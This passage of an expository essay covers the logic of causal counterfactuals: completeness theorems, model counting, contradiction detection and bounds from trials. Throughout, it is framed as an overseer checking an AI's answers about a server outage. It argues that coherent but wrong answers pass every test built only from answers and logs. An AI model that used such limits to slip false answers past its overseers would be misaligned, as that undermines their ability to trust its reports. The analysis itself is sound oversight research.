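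Ibeling and Icard allow infinitely many variables, as long as each has finitely many values and every collection of them has an earliest member in the causal order. The probabilities must also be well defined under every intervention on finitely many variables. The result covers only finitely many answers at a time, which logicians call weak completeness. Barbero and Virtema (2023), in *Strongly complete axiomatization for a logic with probabilistic interventionist counterfactuals*, explain why no system with finite proofs can cover every infinite set of answers. Suppose an AI says that the probability of an outage without the change is greater than zero, but also at most 1/n for every positive whole number n. No model fits all of these answers, but any finite number of them fit some model. Since a finite proof uses only finitely many premises, it can't derive a contradiction from them.

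Barbero and Virtema instead allow rules of inference with infinitely many premises. With two such rules they obtain strong completeness, which also covers infinite sets of answers. Their conditions are narrower in other respects. They require finitely many variables with finitely many values, no feedback, and probabilities that come from counting the rows of a finite table, so that each is a fraction. Their language cannot add or multiply probabilities, but it can express conditions on what happened before and after an intervention in the same sentence, which Ibeling and Icard's has no obvious way to do. An overseer could ask about the afternoons when the service actually failed, then suppose that the change had been absent, and then consider only those afternoons when memory would have held out. Either system is enough for a finite list of answers about an outage.

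### Infinitely many variables

If solutions are unique, a finite list of answers about a system with infinitely many variables needs a model of only the variables it mentions (Theorem 4.2). Systems that change continuously are harder, because the charge on a capacitor or the temperature of a room is a different variable at each instant. *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables* (Peters and Halpern, 2021) discusses a circuit whose capacitor breaks down if its charge exceeds 6. Without intervention, the charge passes 6 just after time 4. If the operators had grounded the capacitor at time 4, the charge would have dropped but later passed 6 anyway. If they had opened the circuit between times 3 and 4, the charge would have stayed below 6.

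Equations are an awkward tool for systems with infinitely many variables, because the absence of feedback no longer guarantees a single solution. Peters and Halpern consider an endless chain in which X₁ equals X₂, X₂ equals X₃, and so on. The chain has no loop, but it has two solutions, all zeros and all ones. Ibeling and Icard's requirement of an earliest member excludes this chain, since each variable depends on one that comes before it in the causal order and there is no first. Moments in time have the same structure, because there is always another moment between the start and any later one.

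Peters and Halpern therefore define a generalised model without equations, a table that lists the possible outcomes for each context and each permitted intervention. The only requirement is that a variable fixed at some value has that value in every outcome. Halpern and Peters supplied sound and complete axioms for these models, provided the language names only countably many values and interventions, meaning they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. They expect the result to hold without this restriction but have not proved it. They had to replace one axiom with a new rule of inference because, with infinitely many values, the axiom would be an infinitely long formula.

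Completeness guarantees less for generalised models than it does in Halpern's theorem. Any table that respects effectiveness counts as a generalised model, even if composition fails in it. The existence of such a model behind a set of answers therefore means little more than that someone could write the answers down. Adding axioms gives narrower classes, such as models with unique outcomes. For finite systems, Peters and Halpern show that a table satisfying all of Halpern's axioms has exactly the same outcomes as some model with equations, but only if every intervention is permitted.

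When only some interventions are allowed, a set of answers can satisfy all the axioms even though no equation model with the same variables fits them. Take a game with two shells, one of which hides a dollar. Suzy turns over one shell, and the house then turns over the other. Both shells end up turned over whichever she picks, but she wins the dollar only if she picks the first. Suppose her two possible picks are the only interventions allowed. The answers about what follows from each pick satisfy all the axioms, but no equation can give her winnings from the state of the shells, because the same state goes with a dollar in one case and nothing in the other. An equation model needs another variable that records which shell she picked.

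If the language also included turning over both shells at once, composition would apply to that intervention. The first answer would then imply that Suzy wins the dollar and the second that she doesn't, which is a contradiction. Halpern's theorem assumes that the language includes all such questions. Halpern and Peters call this assumption critical and show that without it the axioms are no longer complete for models with equations. A question that an overseer simply hasn't asked is still in the language, so coherence requires that it have an answer compatible with the ones already given. The guarantee of a causal model fails only if the overseer and the AI agree to treat certain interventions as meaningless, for example because no engineer could keep the service up while its memory is exhausted.

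## Why can answers from a wrong model pass every check?

The leak model leads the engineers to look for a leak that does not exist, yet its answers obey every axiom. The soundness theorem alone explains this, because it shows that every model in the class obeys the axioms, including models that get the world wrong. The equations X := 1, Y := 1, Z := Y form a recursive model, so everything they imply about the afternoon is coherent. They also give X = Y = Z = 1, which matches the logs. An AI that calculates its answers correctly from these equations will therefore pass both checks.

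Completeness, unlike soundness, rules out the possibility that Halpern's list is missing a law of counterfactual reasoning that would expose the leak model. Suppose a logician proposes a new axiom. If it holds in every model of the class, the old axioms already imply it, so checking it would reveal no additional errors. If it fails in some model, using it would make the overseer reject true answers in possible cases that this model describes correctly.

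The change can affect memory, and memory can affect the outage, without the change affecting the outage. Suppose memory can be normal, high or exhausted. The change raises it from normal to high, but the service goes down only when memory is exhausted. The change therefore makes no difference to the outage under any intervention. An overseer who added to the list the rule that effects always carry through a chain would reject a correct description of this system.

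*Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* summarizes the two theorems by calling composition, effectiveness and reversibility the "necessary and sufficient properties of counterfactuals in any causal model". *CEPAE* (2026), which presents a method for generating counterfactual time series, repeats the phrase. The axioms are necessary because no causal model produces answers that violate them, and sufficient (given the full list) because any answers that satisfy them come from some causal model, though not necessarily the correct one. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) claims only soundness, meaning that the axioms must hold in all causal models, and on that basis measures how well a method obeys them when the true counterfactuals are unavailable.

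Another theory of counterfactuals would not give us a stricter logic either. In the best-known rival, from the philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true if B holds in the possible worlds closest to ours in which A holds. For statements with no "or" in the supposition, Halpern's *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* shows how to turn any recursive causal model into a recursive structure of worlds that makes the same statements true, and how to turn such a structure back into a causal model. So the leak model has a counterpart in Lewis's theory, where memory still runs out in the closest worlds without the change.

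### Any test that sees only answers and facts

The argument about new axioms extends to every other kind of test, whether a statistician, an engineer or a second AI designs it, as long as the test works only from the answers and the observed facts. Suppose that the test never rejects true answers, whichever model in the class is correct. Then it must accept every coherent answer set that fits the facts:

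1. Take any answer set A that is coherent together with the facts F.
2. By completeness, some model M in the class gives every answer in A and also produces F.
3. Consider a case that M describes correctly. The records there show F and the answers in A are true, so the test accepts them.
4. In the actual case, a different model may be correct. But the test receives the same A and the same F, so it gives the same result and accepts A.

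If M is the leak model, step 3 describes an afternoon when there really was a leak. An AI that knew about the leak would give the same answers as the mistaken AI, and the logs would look the same. A test that uses only answers and logs therefore cannot distinguish the two afternoons.

If the AI calculated its answers from a causal model, step 2 needs no theorem, because that model can serve as M. Completeness matters for a source that has no model and makes up its answers one at a time, avoiding only contradictions. Those answers must also pass the test.

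A test that checks the answers against the axioms and the logs never rejects true answers, because the axioms are sound. It is the strictest test with this property, because it rejects everything that any such test can reject.

Letting the test make a few mistakes does not help much. Suppose a randomized test rejects true answers at most 5 percent of the time, whichever model is correct. Its chance of accepting A depends only on A and F, so it accepts the leak model's answers at least 95 percent of the time.

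To improve the test, the overseer has to give it more information, such as the result of an experiment, or rule out some models in advance. If the overseer assumes that the servers could not have had a leak or anything like it, the test can reject the leak model. But it will also reject the true model if the servers did have a leak.

### Counting the answer sets that pass

We can count how many answer sets pass for three yes/no variables on a single afternoon. An intervention can leave each variable alone, set it to 0 or set it to 1, so there are 27 interventions. We can ask about any of the three variables under each one, which makes 81 questions. Effectiveness fixes the answers to the 54 questions about a variable that the intervention sets. The other 27 questions have two possible answers each, so 2^27 = 134,217,728 answer sets satisfy effectiveness.

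Very few of these are coherent. Each coherent set belongs to exactly one recursive model, because 12 of its answers are the entries in the model's equations and these determine the other 15. We can therefore count models instead. Draw an arrow from one variable to another if the first makes a difference in the equation for the second. The number of possible equations for a variable depends on how many arrows point to it:

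- With no arrows there are 2, the constants 0 and 1.
- With one arrow there are 2, which copy the input or reverse it.
- With two arrows there are 10. There are 16 ways to fill in a table with four rows, but 2 of them are constant and 4 depend on only one of the inputs.

Now take the possible patterns of arrows, leaving out those with loops. The single pattern without arrows gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 models. There are six patterns with one arrow, and each also gives 8 models, for a total of 48. Of the 12 patterns with two arrows, nine have no variable that receives both, and these give 9 × 8 = 72 models. In the other three, both arrows point to the same variable, which gives 3 × (2 × 2 × 10) = 120, so two arrows give 192 models altogether. With three arrows there is one pattern for each of the six possible orders of the variables. The last variable receives two arrows, which makes 6 × 40 = 240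 models. The total is 488, or about one answer set in 275,000. (Models with feedback and unique solutions would bring it to 744.)

Of the 488 recursive models, 61 fit the logs. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 for any variable turns one recursive model into another, so each of the eight possible outcomes of the afternoon results from the same number of models, and 488 / 8 = 61.

| Arrows | Recursive models | Models that fit the logs | No outage without the change | Outage even without the change |
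|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 48 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 192 | 24 | 7 | 17 |
| 3 | 240 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 488 | 61 | 18 | 43 |

The model without arrows is X := 1, Y := 1, Z := 1, so no variable depends on another. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) describes a similar image model, a useless one that always returns the original picture. The image model gets perfect scores for composition and reversibility but fails on effectiveness. The model without arrows passes effectiveness as well, because a variable that we set takes the value we give it.

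For the last two columns, every equation must now give 1 when all its inputs are 1. A variable with no incoming arrows is therefore always 1, and a variable with one incoming arrow copies its input. A variable with two incoming arrows has five possible equations. One gives 1 only when both inputs are 1, another when at least one input is 1, and a third when the inputs are equal. The other two each give 0 only when a particular input is 0 and the other is 1.

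The 18 models without an outage are these:

- One arrow: the outage copies the change, Z := X. This is 1 model.
- Two arrows: in 3 models the outage copies the change, and the other arrow connects memory to one of them without pointing to the outage. In 1 model, the correct one, the change acts through memory. In 3 more, the change and memory both point to the outage, and removing the change while memory stays exhausted prevents the outage.
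- Three arrows: if the order is change, outage, memory, the outage copies the change and memory can have any of its five equations, which makes 5 models. If memory comes first, it stays exhausted when the change is removed, and 3 of the outage's five equations then give no outage. If the order is change, memory, outage, then removing the change also saves memory, and 2 of the five equations give no outage.

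Many of the 61 are absurd, such as those in which the outage led the team to deploy the change. Suppose the overseer knows that the order is X, Y, Z. The equations then have seven entries, one for X, two for Y and four for Z. The logs settle three, and the other four can take any values:

- Y[X=0]: memory, without the change
- Z[X=0, Y=0]: the outage, without the change and with memory holding out
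- Z[X=0, Y=1]: the outage, without the change but with memory exhausted
- Z[X=1, Y=0]: the outage, with the change but with memory holding out

This leaves 2^4 = 16 models. Y[X=0] determines which of the next two entries equals Z[X=0], and that entry can be 0 or 1 whatever the others are. So 8 models imply that the outage would not have happened without the change, and the other 8 imply that it still would have. The 16 include both the correct model and the leak model, which differ only in Y[X=0].

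The 43 out of 61 does not mean that the outage had a 70 percent chance of happening anyway, because nothing makes the 61 models equally likely. The proportions also depend on how the overseer describes the afternoon. If the overseer leaves out memory and considers only the change and the outage, three recursive models fit the logs, and one of them correctly implies no outage without the change. With memory included, 18 of 61 models give that answer, or 8 of 16 once the order is known.

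### More questions and more variables

An overseer can't expose the leak model as wrong by asking the AI more questions, because the answers come from the AI. Each answer rules out some of the 61 models, and if the order is known, four answers are enough to leave only one of the 16, but that one is the AI's own model. If the AI uses the leak equations, its answers for the four open entries are 1, 0, 1 and 0, which leave only the leak model. The overseer can then predict all 27 of the AI's answers, but four of them are false: Y[X=0], Y[X=0, Z=0], Y[X=0, Z=1] and Z[X=0].

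Choosing each question based on the previous answers makes no difference, because on an afternoon with a real leak, a well-informed AI would give the same replies, and so the overseer would ask the same questions. Long questioning is useful against an AI that improvises, since more questions give it more chances to contradict itself.

With so few models, the overseer could also check coherence by comparing the answers with every model. Halpern points out that for any fixed, finite list of variables this takes time proportional to the length of the answers, although the number of models may be huge. The comparison shows whether the AI's answers match one of the models, and the leak model is one of them.

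Asking about more variables still leaves the answer open. Each one adds a fact from the logs, but it also adds an equation and makes the later equations longer. With four yes/no variables in a known order, the equations have 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 entries. The logs settle 4 of these, and the other 11 allow 2^11 = 2,048 models. With five variables, 26 entries are open and 67,108,864 models fit. If the change comes first in the order and the outage last, then in exactly half of the models in each case, there would still have been an outage without the change.

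A new variable can refute a particular explanation. Suppose the AI says that memory runs out if the change is live or there is a leak, and the overseer finds a monitoring record that shows no leak. Under the AI's equation, memory would not have run out without the change, so the AI must give up either the equation or its claim that the outage would have happened anyway. It can keep the claim by blaming that afternoon's traffic instead. If the overseer adds a variable for traffic and the logs show that traffic was heavy, the new explanation fits everything on record.

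Researchers on causation face the same difficulty when they choose a model for a real case. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) concludes that people who use a causal model have to justify their choice of it. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) mentions disagreements over which variables to include, and adds that the formalism helps people describe exactly how two models differ but gives them no technique for settling which is right.

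### Valid inferences and true answers

In *Interventionist counterfactuals*, Briggs (2012) distinguishes between a causal-model theory's account of which inferences about counterfactuals are valid and its account of when a counterfactual is true. Validity concerns only whether the conclusion follows from the premises. The premises "without the change, memory would still have run out" and "without the change and with memory exhausted, there would have been an outage" entail that there would have been an outage without the change. This inference is valid, but in the outage case its first premise and its conclusion are both false.

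Briggs considers the account of truth incomplete in that it covers too few sentences. "Had the team kept the previous configuration or added memory, there would have been no outage" supposes one thing or another, and the usual definition of an intervention doesn't specify which variable to set. Briggs counts the sentence as true if there would have been no outage under the first measure, under the second, and under both together.

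This extension lets the overseer ask more kinds of questions, but each sentence is still true or false in a particular model. Briggs gives sound and complete axioms for the larger language and proves completeness much as Halpern does, by building a recursive model from any consistent set of sentences. The leak model therefore passes every check in the larger language too.

Older theories of counterfactuals show a similar division between logic and truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on counterfactuals, philosophers developed theories based on the similarity of worlds mainly to study logic, and did not originally intend them to give the truth conditions of particular counterfactuals. Attempts to use them for that purpose have attracted intense criticism.

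One consequence of Briggs's extension shows how an extra rule can do harm. Modus ponens for counterfactuals is the rule that if A is true, and B would be true if A were, then B is true. It sounds beyond dispute, but it fails in Briggs's logic when B is itself a counterfactual. Take these two statements about the afternoon:

- Memory ran out.
- Had memory run out, then had the change been absent, there would have been an outage.

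The first premise matches the logs. To evaluate the second, we fix memory at "exhausted" and then remove the change. The outage still happens, since Z[X=0, Y=1] = 1, so the second premise is true in the correct model. Modus ponens would then give "had the change been absent, there would have been an outage", which is false in the correct model and true in the leak model. An overseer who used this rule as a check would reject the correct model's answers and accept the leak model's.

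Vandenburgh, in *Causal Models and the Logic of Counterfactuals*, regards the loss of modus ponens as a defect and instead defines interventions as changes to the background conditions that leave all the equations in place. Supposing something that actually happened then changes nothing, so modus ponens holds and the second statement about the outage is false. The choice of model still matters just as much. In one of Vandenburgh's examples, a court orders an execution, a captain signals, and two shooters fire. In a model where the shooters fire only on the signal, the sentence "If the first shooter had fired, the captain would have signalled" is true. In a model with an added background variable that allows the first shooter to fire without a signal, the same sentence can be false, although both models obey the same logic.

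## What does a failed check show?

Suppose the overseer finds that the answers break an axiom. The axioms are sound, so if some recursive model correctly describes the afternoon, the true answers obey all of them. At least one of the answers must therefore be false. The overseer can be sure of this without an experiment, but only if such a model exists and all the answers concern the same afternoon.

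### One contradiction, several repairs

The AI's first three answers were contradictory. It said that without the change, memory would have held out (Y[X=0] = 0) but there would still have been an outage (Z[X=0] = 1). It also said that if someone had made sure that memory held out as well, there would have been no outage (Z[X=0, Y=0] = 0). Changing any one of these answers removes the contradiction, and each corrected set of answers fits a different model that also matches the logs. All three models below have X := 1.

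| Answer the AI changes | Other equations | Outage without the change? | False answers before | False answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y[X=0] becomes 1 | Y := 1, Z := Y | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| Z[X=0] becomes 0 | Y := X, Z := Y | No | 1 | 0 |
| Z[X=0, Y=0] becomes 1 | Y := X, Z := 1 | Yes | 1 | 2 |

Only one repair leads to the correct model. The other two leave the AI with more false answers than before, and one of them produces the leak model. An overseer who points out the contradiction and asks the AI to resolve it may therefore get answers that are coherent but further from the truth. An AI that is confident about the outage will probably keep that answer and change what it said about memory, although the outage answer is the one it should change.

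A failed check also doesn't refute the answer the overseer cares about most. Suppose the AI says, correctly, that without the change, memory would have held out and there would have been no outage. It then adds that if the change had not been made and someone had also ensured that memory held out, there would have been an outage. These answers are incoherent together, but the first is still true.

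To show that a particular answer is false, the overseer needs independent grounds for trusting everything else in the contradiction. The logs sometimes provide them. For example, "With the change in place, the service would have stayed up" conflicts only with two logged facts, so that answer must be false. A violation of effectiveness is even easier to trace, because it involves only one answer. The three answers above all concern an afternoon without the change, so the logs can't show which are false. The overseer can still work out a minimum number of false answers. Withdrawing all the false answers would always restore coherence, so if restoring it requires withdrawing at least five answers, at least five are false.

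### Feedback with several equilibria

True answers can break the axioms if no model of the assumed class describes the case. In Halpern's small example, which has the same form as the loop of crashes and retries, two yes/no variables copy each other (X := Y and Y := X), so both can be 0 or both can be 1. If "would" means "in every solution", an AI that rejects both "there would have been crashes" and "there would have been no crashes" is right about the loop but violates definiteness.

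Halpern suggests reading the solutions as equilibria, as with supply and demand or populations of rabbits and wolves. Attaching times to the variables shows whether and how the system reaches an equilibrium. Suppose crashes and retries each take the value the other had a minute before. A loop that starts with both continues with both, and one that starts with neither continues with neither. A loop that starts with only crashes alternates between crashes and retries and never reaches equilibrium. The timed model is recursive, so all the axioms apply again, provided that the overseer asks about retries at a specific time, such as noon, and not about retries in general.

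Alternatively, we can weaken the axioms. Halpern's version of reversibility for this wider class concerns what holds in *some* solution, and also requires all the remaining variables to agree. From "no retries without crashes" and "no crashes without retries", we can then infer only that the loop has a solution with neither, which is true and consistent with logs full of crashes.

The weaker check also rejects fewer answers. The wider class includes equations with no solution, and any claim about "every solution" of such equations is trivially true. Halpern points out that with infinitely many variables there is always a model in which no intervention has a solution. Every plain list of answers fits that model, even one that includes "if memory had held out, memory would have run out". An overseer who wants to avoid rejecting any true answer, whatever the system, can therefore end up with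 a check that rejects nothing.

### Laws that leave the outcome open

Barbero studies laws that allow several outcomes from the same causes. Suppose Alice tossed a coin and it landed heads, and we ask what would have happened if she had tossed it. In Barbero's semantics, the intervention starts the toss afresh, so the coin might have landed tails, even though Alice did toss it and got heads. Barbero defends this by pointing out that in the world the intervention produces, something outside the system forces the toss, so it is not the actual world.

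This conflicts with the consistency principle, which is the simplest use of composition. The overseer needs that principle to compare answers with the logs. Suppose that with the change live, memory sometimes runs out and sometimes doesn't, and nothing in the background conditions determines which. Then "With the change in place, the service might have stayed up" is true even of an afternoon when the change was live and the service went down.

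Some chance outcomes should stay fixed under an intervention, though. In another of Barbero's examples, Bob tosses a coin on one planet while Alice stands still on another. If we force Alice to jump, Bob's coin should stay as it landed, because her jump has no influence on it. Barbero therefore defines interventions so that any variable that doesn't depend on the intervened one keeps its value. This rule also preserves the earlier judgement that calling tails would have won the $10,000, since the call doesn't affect the coin.

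Effectiveness still holds in Barbero's system, and composition holds for claims about what might have happened. If an intervention might lead to an outcome in which memory runs out and the service fails, then the service might still fail when we also fix memory at "exhausted". The overseer can use these weaker rules, but only after finding out whether the AI means "would" or "might".

Whether an overseer should accept chance as an excuse for a contradiction depends on the source of the chance. Barbero contrasts a cannonball, whose landing point varies because the law leaves out the wind, with a silver atom in a magnetic field, whose path many physicists consider unpredictable in principle. Adding the wind to the context makes the cannonball model deterministic again. Most software failures are of this kind. For example, the timing of two processes may determine whether memory runs out, and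 that timing belongs in the context even if no log recorded it. Once it is included, the ordinary axioms apply, and randomness does not excuse a contradiction.

### Closest worlds instead of interventions

An AI that has learned from ordinary English may be answering about the closest worlds of Lewis and Stalnaker's theory rather than about interventions. Closeness in that theory need not follow the causal mechanisms. Halpern shows that composition and effectiveness still hold there, but definiteness requires a single closest world for each supposition, which Stalnaker assumed and Lewis did not. Reversibility can fail even when the closest world is unique.

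Halpern's counterexample is abstract, but we can read it as a story about a power flicker and two clocks. In the actual world there is no flicker and both clocks are right. The next closest world has a flicker and two correct clocks, and after that comes one with a flicker and two wrong clocks. Every other world is farther away, including those where the clocks disagree after a flicker. Three statements are then true:

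- Had there been a flicker and the main clock been wrong, the backup would have been wrong.
- Had there been a flicker and the backup been wrong, the main clock would have been wrong.
- Had there been a flicker, both clocks would have been right.

By reversibility, the statements about a wrong clock imply that a flicker would have made both clocks wrong, which contradicts the last statement. Someone who accepts all three is probably treating one wrong clock as evidence about the other. If the overseer asked what tampering with one clock would do, the failed check is still useful because it shows that at least one statement is a false answer to that question.

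Galles and Pearl knew that Lewis's framework does not enforce reversibility, but they still concluded that, "for recursive models", the equations restrict counterfactuals no more than Lewis's theory does. Read literally, this can't be right, since every recursive causal model obeys reversibility and the clocks do not. As Halpern observes, they argued that the relevant axioms of Lewis's theory hold in causal models, which supports at most the converse, that Lewis's theory adds no restrictions to causal models.

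Recursive causal models match only a subclass of Lewis's structures. In this subclass the variables have an order, and supposing something about a later variable never changes an earlier one. The clocks are not in this subclass, whichever clock we put first. Pearl told Halpern in 2010 that he had meant the words "for recursive models" to restrict Lewis's structures too. Read that way, the claim is correct for suppositions without "or", but the original argument doesn't establish it.

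Halpern shows what is wrong with the argument by applying it to models with feedback and unique solutions, where it should work equally well. Take three switches in a ring, each of which is on exactly when the one before it is on and the one after it is off. Turning on switch 1 turns on switch 2 and leaves 3 off. Turning on 2 turns on 3 and leaves 1 off, and turning on 3 turns on 1 and leaves 2 off. These equations have one solution under every intervention, so the answers satisfy every axiom up to reversibility. But no ordering of worlds can produce them:

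1. Consider a closest world in which at least one switch is on, and suppose that switch 1 is on there.
2. No world with switch 1 on is closer, so what would follow from turning on switch 1 holds here. Switch 2 is on and switch 3 is off.
3. Since switch 2 is on, this is also a closest world with switch 2 on, so switch 3 must be on. That contradicts step 2.
4. The ring is symmetrical, so starting with switch 2 or 3 leads to the same contradiction.

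Galles and Pearl set aside one of Lewis's axioms as irrelevant because it has "or" in the supposition, and their language could not express an "or" there. The proof above begins with "switch 1, 2 or 3 is on" but ends with a conclusion about suppositions that contain no "or", so an axiom can matter to a conclusion even if it cannot be stated in the conclusion's language.

For models with feedback, then, neither theory is stricter than the other. Halpern doubts this matters much in real cases, because he knows of no interesting situation that calls for a model with feedback and unique solutions. The recursive axioms, however, are stricter than Lewis's theory. If an overseer uses them, some answers that are true by closeness will fail the check, but every coherent set of answers will fit some structure of Lewis's kind.

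### Questions that change the case

The overseer may also cause the contradiction. In Barbero's example, someone has pressed exactly one of two switches, and we don't know which. If someone had pressed the left switch, the right one might have been on, since it may be the one already pressed. Likewise, if someone had pressed the right switch, the left one might have been on. From these two answers, even the weakened form of reversibility implies that both switches might be on now, which we know is false. The two answers are true because of different possible situations, but the axiom holds only within a single situation.

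This can happen in the outage example if there was a power cut that evening. When asked whether the service would have gone down without the change, the AI considers the whole day and answers yes. It then considers only the afternoon when answering the questions about memory. It gives the three contradictory answers in the table, but each is true of the period it considered.

An intervention can be ambiguous too. "Had memory held out" might mean that the engineers had installed more memory, which would have prevented the outage. It might also mean that they had restarted the servers every hour, which would have interrupted the service. Each reading gives a true answer, but the two answers together violate equality. Writing Y=0 for both wrongly assumes that the method of saving memory makes no difference to Z.

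Before calling an answer false, the overseer should ask again, specifying the time and the method, preferably in a fresh session where the AI can't see its earlier answers. Otherwise the AI may adjust its new answers to fit the old ones, and the overseer won't know whether that or the new wording removed the contradiction.

### The cost of finding a contradiction

The contradictions so far involve only a few answers, but a contradiction can involve many more. Suppose a server has three on/off switches whose positions nobody recorded, and an alarm that sounded. For each of the eight possible combinations of positions, the AI says that the alarm would have been silent if the switches had been set that way. Since the alarm did sound, each answer implies, by composition, that the switches were not in that combination. Any seven of these answers are coherent, because the switches may have been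 in the remaining combination, but all eight together are contradictory, because the switches must have been in one of them.

An overseer will not find a direct violation of composition in this list, because applying the axiom requires the actual positions of the switches, and no answer gives them. With ten switches, the contradiction requires all 1,024 answers, because any 1,023 of them are coherent.

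The difficulty of detecting such contradictions depends on what counts as the input. For a fixed, finite set of variables, comparing the answers with every model takes linear time (Halpern's Theorem 4.1), but only because the number of models counts as a constant, which can be enormous. For yes/no variables in a known order and a single context, there are 128 recursive models with three variables, about two billion with five, and more than 10^307 with ten.

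If the variables are part of the input, the problem is NP-complete for recursive models (Theorem 4.4). This means that a proposed solution is quick to verify, but no known method always finds one quickly. The result holds even for plain lists of answers without "or" or "not". Halpern's proof uses many alarms that all sounded. For each alarm, the list includes the answer that it would have been silent under a particular combination of three switch settings. Each answer excludes one combination, and the list is coherent only if some setting of all the switches avoids every exclusion. Deciding whether such a setting exists is 3-satisfiability, a standard hard problem in computer science. The theorem concerns the worst case, and many actual lists will be easy to check.

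If a sample of the answers contains a contradiction, the full set does too, because further answers cannot remove it. But a coherent sample may belong to an incoherent set. In the example with ten switches, an overseer who asks a random half of the 1,024 questions is certain to miss the contradiction.

Asking different questions helps more than asking additional ones of the same kind. If the overseer asks where the ten switches actually were, the AI's reply will contradict one of its 1,024 answers about the alarm, and the overseer can go straight to that one. Halpern's proof that a solution is quick to verify suggests a general procedure:

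1. For each intervention, ask the AI for the value of every variable under discussion, along with a causal order for the variables.
2. Check that each outcome gives the fixed variables the values they were fixed at.
3. Compare the outcomes in pairs, with the logs as the outcome of no intervention. If a variable that neither intervention fixes has different values in the two, some earlier variable must differ as well.

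If every pair passes, some recursive model produces all the outcomes. In the outage contradiction, the AI's outcome for X=0 is no change, memory fine, outage. Its outcome for X=0 and Y=0 is no change, memory fine, no outage. The pair fails because the service differs although every earlier variable has the same value. For 200 outcomes there are 19,900 pairs, which a computer can compare almost instantly. Filling in the values that nobody had asked about is harder, and the AI has to do it.

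## Can observation and experiment settle what the axioms leave open?

Even when the overseer knows the order of events, 16 models of the afternoon fit the logs, and they give different answers about the outage. The engineers could collect records from other days, or run experiments that deploy the change on some servers and keep the previous configuration on others. Both kinds of data rule out many models, but for nearly all systems, some counterfactual answers remain undetermined however much data the engineers collect.

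### Observation, intervention and counterfactual

Bareinboim and colleagues sort causal questions into three layers, which they call the Pearl Causal Hierarchy after the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

| Layer | Activity | Question about the servers |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Seeing | How often do servers with the change go down? |
| Intervention | Doing | How often would servers go down if we deployed the change on all of them? |
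| Counterfactual | Imagining | This server had the change and went down. Would it have gone down without the change? |

A full causal model, with a probability for each context, answers questions at all three layers. Its counterfactual answers determine its answers at the other two. For example, if we know how every server would behave with and without the change, we can work out how many would go down under either policy.

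It is harder to infer a drug's effect from observation alone. In the example of the drug that helps only patients with a natural resistance, 74 percent of the patients who take the drug survive, against 32 percent of those who don't. But only 25 percent of all patients would survive if everyone took the drug, against 40 percent if nobody did. The drug looks good in the records because doctors prescribe it mainly for a symptom that only resistant patients have. A randomized trial avoids this error because a coin flip determines who gets the drug.

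The trial would show that the drug does harm on average, but not whether the doctors' own choices had been good. According to the model's equations, they had been good, because about 90 percent of the patients who survived without the drug would have died with it.

### Two opposite models of one trial

Suppose that researchers give a treatment to a randomly chosen half of a large group of patients, and that 50 percent of the patients in each half recover. Let T=1 mean that a patient receives the treatment and R=1 that the patient recovers. U is a background condition, such as a gene, that is 1 for half of the patients and 0 for the rest. Bareinboim and colleagues adapt a construction of Pearl's to give two models that both fit this trial:

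- **No effect:** R := U. Patients with U=1 recover and the others don't, with or without the treatment.
- **Help and harm:** R := U for treated patients, and R := 1 − U for untreated patients. The treatment cures everyone with U=1 and prevents the recovery of everyone with U=0.

A treated patient who recovered has U=1 in both models. Without the treatment, this patient would still have recovered in the no-effect model but not in the help-and-harm model. So the chance that the patient needed the treatment to recover is 0 in the first model and 1 in the second.

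A larger trial could not distinguish the models, because both predict exactly the same recovery rate in each arm. Both also satisfy every causal axiom. If one AI tells the patient that the treatment made the difference and another AI denies it, each answer comes from a coherent model that would fit the data from a trial of any size.

Measuring U would distinguish the two explanations. Under the help-and-harm model, every patient with U=1 recovers with the treatment and none recovers without it. But if doctors divide the patients by every trait they can measure and still find 50 percent recovery in both arms of each group, both explanations remain possible, because whether the treatment helps or harms a patient may depend on a trait they can't measure.

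### Bounds from the axioms and the data

When the two recovery rates differ, the trial rules out some counterfactual answers. Suppose 70 percent of the treated patients recover and 20 percent of the untreated patients do. Definiteness and equality imply that each patient has exactly one outcome with the treatment and exactly one without it, so there are four possible types of patient. Composition implies that a treated patient's recorded outcome is R[T=1] and an untreated patient's is R[T=0]. Because the researchers assigned the treatment at random, both arms contain the four types in the same proportions, apart from sampling error.

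Let *a* be the percentage of patients who would recover whether or not they were treated. The 70 percent who recover in the treated arm are these patients plus those who recover only if treated. The 20 percent who recover in the untreated arm are these patients plus those who recover only if untreated.

| Type of patient | Share (percent) | If *a* = 20 | If *a* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | *a* | 20 | 0 |
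| Recovers only if treated | 70 − *a* | 50 | 70 |
| Recovers only if untreated | 20 − *a* | 0 | 20 |
| Recovers neither way | 10 + *a* | 30 | 10 |

No share can be negative, so *a* lies between 0 and 20. Between 50 and 70 percent of the patients therefore recover only if treated. Among the treated patients who recovered, the proportion who would not have recovered without treatment is (70 − *a*)/70, which is between 71 and 100 percent. An AI that puts this proportion at 40 percent contradicts the trial results. If one AI puts it at 75 percent and another at 95, the trial results can't establish which is right. They are still enough for a court that asks only whether the treatment more probably than not made the difference, because the whole range is above 50 percent.

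*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) derives bounds of this kind and proves that they are sharp, meaning that no narrower bounds are valid, because every value inside them comes from some causal model that fits the data. The paper calls the share of patients who recover only if treated the probability of necessity and sufficiency, and the same share among treated patients who recovered the probability of necessity. *Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 1994) had already given a general procedure for bounding counterfactual probabilities. For treatments and outcomes with more than two values, *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) reports a single theorem that covers every discrete case.

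Records from outside the trial can narrow the range further. Suppose that of every 100 patients who choose for themselves, 70 take the treatment and 60 of them recover, while 30 decline it and 20 of them recover. These 80 patients would each recover under at least one of the two options, the one they chose. The trial showed that only 20 in 100 would recover untreated, so at least 60 in 100 must recover only if treated. The range therefore shrinks from 50–70 percent to 60–70 percent. If 90 in 100 had recovered under their own choice, the same argument would give at least 70, and the range would shrink to exactly 70 percent.

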